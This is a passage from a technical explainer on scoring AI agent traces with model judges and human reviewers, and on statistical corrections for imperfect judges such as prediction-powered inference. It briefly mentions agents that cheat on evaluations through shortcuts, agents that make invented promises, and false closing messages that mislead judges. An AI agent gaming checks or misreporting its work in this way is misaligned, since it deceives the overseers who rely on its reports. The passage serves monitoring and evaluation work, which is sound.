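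According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, early versions of this design deliberately flagged too much, because people could discard false alarms but would never see cases the models missed. Disagreements between the models helped the team find unclear rules. Giving the models the intended solution cut false alarms, which is plausible because a model that doesn't know the usual approach can easily mistake an unusual one for a shortcut.

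These accounts are practical advice, and none is a controlled comparison of methods. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey from November, still lists among the field's open challenges whether logs contain enough evidence and whether analysts draw valid conclusions from them.

### One trace through the review loop

Working teams combine these practices into a loop. Model judges score traces, human reviewers check some of the verdicts, and the team uses the reviewers' labels to improve the judges. The example below is invented but follows practices that Pan and colleagues, CAISI, and Dubois and colleagues describe. The agent is the one that answered a question about bus ridership with "15%, because of free fares."

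1. **Sampling.** The team's software stores the trace, then selects it as part of a random sample of the week's traffic.
2. **Judging.** Three models check whether the trace supports every claim in the answer. Two pass it and one fails it. The software attaches each verdict to the trace, with the judge's explanation and the steps it cited.
3. **Routing.** Because the judges disagree, the software sends the trace to a reviewer. It also sends the reviewer a few traces on which the judges agreed.
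4. **Review.** The reviewer, who can't see the verdicts, reads both pages that the agent retrieved. Neither mentions fares, so she labels the answer "unsupported".
5. **Recalibration.** The team reads the two mistaken explanations and finds that both judges treated the effect of free fares as common knowledge. It adds a rule that any stated cause needs a source, with this trace as an example. It then reruns the judges on stored human labels that it didn't use to write the rule, and keeps the rule if agreement improves.

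The traces on which the judges agreed matter because looking for disagreements can't reveal mistakes that every vote shares, such as most of the invented promises that Mohammadi's judge missed. Routing traces by a single judge's stated confidence can be even less useful if the judge nearly always reports high confidence, as the simple judge of phone agents did.

Routing also makes the judges look worse than they are if the team pools the labels. Suppose the judges score 2,000 traces and disagree on 200. Reviewers read all 200 and find that the majority verdict was wrong on 60. They also read 90 of the other 1,800 and find 2 mistakes. The pooled error rate is 62 out of 290, or 21%. But at a rate of 2 in 90, the 1,800 traces would contain about 40 mistakes, so the estimated error rate for all the traces is (60 + 40) / 2,000 = 5%. That estimate is rough because 40 of the 100 estimated mistakes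 are extrapolated from only two.

One drawback of recalibration is that scores from before and after a rubric change aren't comparable. If the share of supported answers falls from 90% to 85% in the week the team adds its rule about causes, the agent may not have changed. The team can find out by running the new judge on some older traces. Dubois and colleagues also advise revalidating the whole setup whenever the judge model changes.

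### Cost, reviewer time and privacy

Having a model read traces is usually cheaper than producing them. The leaderboard's runs cost $40,000 and contain about 2.5 billion tokens. At the price that Kapoor and colleagues list for GPT-5, $1.25 per million input tokens, reading them all once would cost about $3,100. Asking six questions in separate passes would raise that to about $19,000, and every rubric revision requires more reading. Kapoor and colleagues analysed only about a tenth of their runs, and Dubois and colleagues tried their refusal scanner on ten traces before adding more.

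Human reviewers' time is scarcer. Wynne and Ududec (2025) report in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* that many of AISI's 6,390 transcripts contain more than 10,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a 10,000-word transcript takes 40 minutes to read, and 6,390 transcripts of that length would take about 4,300 hours. Reviewing production traces may be quicker, because 68% of the deployed agents in Pan and colleagues' survey take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Even at ten minutes each, the 290 reviews in the example above would take about 48 hours.

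Reading a few logs closely takes time, but Kirgis and colleagues argue that it yields more information than more test runs. They are clearly right about broken tasks, since running one again only repeats the wrong verdict.

Privacy limits who can read traces. Pan and colleagues found that 69% of deployed agents retrieve confidential or sensitive data, and any outside judge or reviewer who receives their traces receives that data too. One team they interviewed handles medical records and has a contract that bars its model provider from training on those records. Dubois and colleagues suggest filtering out personal information before analysis, and Kirgis and colleagues recommend a mix of anonymisation and restricted access for independent evaluators.

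Redaction can also remove evidence that a judge needs. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that paid for flights with the wrong credit card. If the software replaces every card number with "removed", no judge or reviewer can detect that mistake. Replacing each number with a code unique to that card would hide the number but still show that the agent charged a different card from the one the customer chose.

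## Statistics for estimating quality from an imperfect judge

A team that has judged 2,000 traces usually wants to know the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. The share that the judge passed differs from this because it includes failures the judge missed and excludes successes it rejected. If the team knows how often each error happens, it can estimate the true success rate from the judge's pass rate. Doctors face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the usual solution in an epidemiology journal in 1978.

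### Working back from the pass rate

The formula uses the judge's sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and its specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate. If θ is the true success rate, the judge's pass rate *p* has two parts:

*p* = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

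If a judge with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity passes 60% of runs, the estimated success rate is (0.60 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.70, or 57.1%. The denominator is Youden's *J* again. We can check the estimate with 700 runs, of which 400 (57.1%) are successes. The judge passes 360 of the successes and 60 of the 300 failures, for a total of 420 runs, or 60%.

The size and direction of the error depend on the agent's true success rate. This judge would give an agent with a 30% success rate a pass rate of 41%, and one with a 90% success rate a pass rate of 83%. The two rates match only when the agent succeeds exactly two thirds of the time.

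In practice, the team has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from runs that people have labelled, and those estimates are uncertain too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate:

Var(θ) ≈ [ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/*m*₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/*m*₁ ] / *J*²

Here *n* is the number of judged runs, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of labelled failures and successes. With 1,000 judged runs and 100 labels of each kind, the 57.1% estimate has a 95% margin of error of about ±8.1 points. Treating the judge as perfect would give 60% ± 3.0 points.

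Judging a million more runs would narrow the corrected margin only to ±6.8, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels. Having people label 200 random runs and ignoring the judge would give a margin of ±6.9. The judge therefore saves almost no human work here, even though it agrees with people on 86% of runs.

Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge beats human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be above about 85%, even with unlimited judged runs and an agent that succeeds half the time. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the threshold is about 93%. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, none of the seven judges tested was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another test of chatbot answers.

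The correction removed most of the bias on Chatbot Arena. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they averaged 18 to 27 points wide.

### When the judge is easier on one agent

Equal error rates only shrink the gap between two agents, from 10 points to 7 if *J* is 0.7, but unequal ones can reverse the order. In this example, the judge's sensitivity is 90% for both agents:

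| | True success rate | Specificity | Pass rate | Corrected with 80% specificity for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 90% | 50% | 43% |
| Agent B | 45% | 70% | 57% | 53% |

Agent B is worse but gets a pass rate 7 points higher. Correcting both scores with the average specificity widens this false gap to 10 points, because the correction divides by *J*. The team can recover the right order only by measuring specificity separately for each agent.

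*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found that one judge's false-positive rate ranged from 4.7% to 17.9%. For agents that fail 70% of the time, that difference changes the measured pass rate by about nine points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, documents a full reversal. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points when Mistral Large was the judge:

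| | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −3.7 |

In biology, the shared correction put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points, although Gemma was actually ahead. Correcting each model separately avoided this false confidence, but the resulting interval, from −64 to +53 points, was too wide to show which model was ahead.

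Checking the judge would have revealed the problem in biology, where its *J* was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. In mathematics, the difference in *J* was small enough to be due to chance, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a lead with high confidence when the models were practically tied. The best judges of phone agents have a *J* of about 0.8, far better than these judges, so errors this large are unlikely there, though smaller errors could still change the order of closely ranked agents.

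*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that weak judges can also reverse rankings in a predictable way. Suppose a judge grades yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and every agent correctly answers at least the questions the judge does. Any further question an agent gets right is one the judge got wrong, so the judge marks the agent down and the best agent ranks last. Real models' correct answers overlap less neatly, but when Dorner and colleagues graded ten leading models on MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam, using answers from Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, the ranking changed a great deal.

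A judge that agrees with the truth on 90% of an agent's runs can still overstate or understate the agent's success rate by as much as 10 points. If a team knows only that the judge has 90% agreement on each of two agents, it can be sure the judge will rank them correctly only if their true success rates differ by more than 20 points.

### Alarms for rare faults

Suppose a team uses a judge to flag faulty runs, and 5% of runs have a fault. With the 61.3% recall and 33% false-alarm rate of the reply-only judge from the refund-desk experiment, 1,000 runs would produce these counts:

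| | Runs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 50 | 31 |
| Clean | 950 | 314 |

Only 31 of the 345 flags are correct, a precision of about 9%. On the experiment's test set, where three quarters of the traces were faulty, the same judge had a precision of 85%.

A judge with no observed false alarms can have the same problem. The step-checking judge's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%, and Mohammadi points out that its precision could then be as low as 55% if faults made up 5% of traffic. If faults made up 1% of traffic, the same calculation gives 19%. Showing with equal confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1% would take about 370 fault-free runs with no flags.

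The correction formula can in principle recover the fault rate from these flags. The reply-only judge flags 34.4% of runs, and with its exact error rates the formula returns the correct fault rate, 5%. But if the team believed the false-alarm rate was 36% instead of 33%, the formula would return an impossible −6%. Mohammadi's 100 clean runs are compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from 24% to 43%, so this judge can't measure rare faults, however many traces it scores.

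### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take a different approach to combining many cheap predictions with a few trusted labels. The team doesn't have to estimate sensitivity or specificity. It measures how far the judge's average is from the human average on the labelled runs, then subtracts that difference from the judge's average on all the others:

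estimate = (judge's pass rate on *N* unlabelled runs) − (judge's pass rate − human pass rate on *n* labelled runs)

The second part is called the rectifier. The 95% interval is the estimate ± 1.96 × √(σ²_diff/*n* + σ²_judge/*N*), where σ²_diff is the variance across runs of the difference between the judge's verdict and the human label, and σ²_judge is the variance of the judge's verdicts. If the judge is usually right, most of those differences are zero, so the interval is narrow.

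As an invented example, a judge passes 60% of 2,000 runs. People then label another 100 runs, chosen at random, which the judge also scores:

| | Judge passes | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Person labels "success" | 56 | 6 |
| Person labels "failure" | 8 | 30 |

The judge passed 64 of these runs and the people passed 62, so the rectifier is 2 points and the estimate is 60 − 2 = 58%. The human labels alone would have given 62%. The estimate is lower because the labelled runs happened to be slightly better than average, with the judge passing 64% of them and 60% of the rest.

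| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, treated as perfect | 60% | ±2.1 |
| 100 human labels alone | 62% | ±9.5 |
| Correction formula | 56% | ±10.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 58% | ±7.6 |
| PPI++ | 59% | ±6.9 |

The last row uses a refinement from *PPI++* (2023), which puts a weight λ on the judge:

estimate = human pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on unlabelled runs − judge's pass rate on labelled runs)

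A λ of 1 gives the original method, and a λ of 0 ignores the judge. The data determine the best value, which is about 0.67 here. With a poor judge, λ falls towards zero, so the result is essentially never worse than using the human labels alone. In the example, the PPI++ estimate is about as precise as one from 190 human labels alone.

The correction formula did worst of the methods that use human labels, and there is a theoretical reason for this. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the formula in large samples when the labelled runs are a random subset of all runs. PPI++ also did better on Fiedler's biology questions, where it put Gemma ahead. But it estimated the lead at 15 points when the true lead was 5, and its interval excluded the true value.

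The guarantee depends on two conditions that are easy to break when scoring traces. The first is that the runs people label must be selected at random. Labelling only runs on which judges disagreed, or that users complained about, would give the wrong rectifier. Some kinds of run can be labelled more often than others, as long as each run is selected at random with a known probability. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests a method of this kind, designed to stay valid whenever the team decides to stop labelling. In simulations, its intervals remained valid even when the judges were biased, made mostly the same mistakes, or all failed together on 8% of cases, though bad judges increased the number of human labels needed.

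The predictions must also be independent of the data used for the estimate, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains. A team that rewrites its rubric until the judge matches 100 labelled runs can't use those runs for the rectifier, because the judge will look more accurate on them than it is elsewhere.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on problems such as classifying galaxies and measuring deforestation. In six comparisons, none of which involved a model judge, it needed 15% to 60% fewer labels than the classical method to reach a conclusion.

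Dorner and colleagues derived a limit for judges. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels, no unbiased method can stretch the human labels by more than a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

Equivalently, the judge can replace at most a fraction ρ² of the human labels, however many runs it scores. Their main theorem is that ρ² is at most one half whenever the judge's agreement with the truth is no higher than the agent's success rate, so such a judge can replace at most half the human labels.

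That condition holds when the judge's raw agreement with the truth is no higher than the agent's success rate, which is the agreement a judge would get by always answering "success". For example, if an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks, a judge with 92% sensitivity and 72% specificity has 90% agreement, the same as always answering "success", and could save at most 30% of the labels. By symmetry, the limit also applies when an agent usually fails and the judge agrees with the truth no more often than one that always answers "fail".

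Some judges of agents are better than this. The error counts reported for the GPT-4o judge on AgentRewardBench give a ρ² of 0.44, so it could save up to 44% of labels on a similar mix of runs. For the simple phone judge with GPT-5-mini, ρ² is 0.67, so it could save up to two thirds. Both judges agreed with people more often than a constant verdict would, so the theorem doesn't cap their savings at half. But both figures pool several agents, and the saving could be smaller for a single strong agent.

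In Dorner and colleagues' tests with models from 2024, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Having the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped, but the factor was still below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. The theorem holds regardless of when the models were made, so as agents improve, a judge has to improve too to save the same share of labels.

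The limit assumes that people label a uniform random sample and that the method uses no information about the runs beyond the verdicts. Dividing runs into groups and sampling within each can help, though in the paper's tests it rarely raised the factor above two. Judging may also be easier than doing the task, which could help more. If a judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the agent, the cap rises from two to eight. A judge that can check a refund by querying the database may well have that advantage over the agent, but one that has to redo a research question to check the answer probably doesn't.

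### When the traffic, the agent or the judge changes

Human labels are expensive, so teams want to reuse them. Whether they can depends on what has changed since people made the labels:

| Change | Correction formula with old labels | Prediction-powered inference with old labels |
|---|---|---|
| The success rate changes but the judge's error rates don't | Still valid | Biased |
| Users send new kinds of request that the judge handles differently | Biased | Usually biased |
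| The team replaces the agent | Valid only if the judge's error rates are the same for both agents | Usually biased |
| The team replaces the judge or edits its prompt | Valid after the new judge scores the old labelled runs | Valid after the same step |

The first row shows the main advantage of the correction formula. Suppose people labelled runs when the agent succeeded 30% of the time. The judge, with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, passed 41% of runs, so the rectifier is 11 points. The agent later improves to 70%, and the judge passes 69%. Subtracting the old 11 points gives 58%, which misses 12 of the 40 points of improvement. The correction formula gives the correct 70%. Angelopoulos and colleagues have a separate version of the rectifier method for such changes, which also uses the judge's error rates to estimate the true success rate.

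Stable error rates are a strong assumption, however. The GPT-4o judge on AgentRewardBench passed 2% of failed runs on one benchmark and 24% on another, so a different mix of tasks would change its specificity even if the judge and agent stayed the same. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting the estimate for each group, and combining the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also allows error rates to differ between groups, but estimates the judge's reliability and the agent's success rate together. Each additional group needs its own labels.

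The same assumption means that a judge's error rates on inserted faults can't be used to correct its scores on real traffic. Judges have found inserted faults far more easily than natural ones, so the corrected success rate would probably be too high.

For a new agent, Fiedler recommends measuring *J* on both agents before sharing error rates between them. That requires labelled runs from both, so teams still have to do much of the labelling that sharing was meant to avoid. A new judge takes less work because it can score the stored runs without any new human work. Teams also have to rescore those runs after changes that they may not think of as a new judge. In the refund-desk experiment, updating the software that ran the judge model changed how often the judge flagged runs.

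### When the human labels are wrong

All these methods assume the human labels are correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the labels contain errors, the measured sensitivity and false-positive rate describe the judge's agreement with the annotator instead of its accuracy.

Suppose reviewers label successes and failures correctly 90% of the time, and half of the labelled runs are successes. If their mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity will appear to have 83% and 73%. Now the team uses those figures on a later batch with a true success rate of 70%:

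| | Success rate |
|---|---|
| True rate | 70% |
| Judge's pass rate | 69% |
| Correction formula with the measured error rates | 75% |
| Reviewers, if they labelled every run | 66% |

The corrected figure is further from the truth than the raw one. Prediction-powered inference with fresh labels from the same reviewers would give about 66%, an accurate estimate of what the reviewers would say.

If the team knows the reviewers' error rates, it can correct for them first. It can measure those rates with hidden test items whose answers are known. The specialists who checked claims for *DeepFact* made enough mistakes on such items to show that reviewer error is a real problem. The method in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* also requires the judge's mistakes to be independent of the reviewers', given the correct label. That is doubtful for agent traces, because a confident but false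 closing message can fool both. Shared mistakes make the judge look more accurate than it is, and more labels from the same reviewers won't reveal them.

The choice of reviewers can matter more than their error rate. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from two panels. The correlation was 0.55 with three experts and 0.04 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings had a reliability coefficient of 0.83, but they varied with the article being summarised and not significantly with the system that wrote the summary. A team that used those ratings to correct its judge could get a narrow interval around an estimate that hardly differs between good and bad systems.
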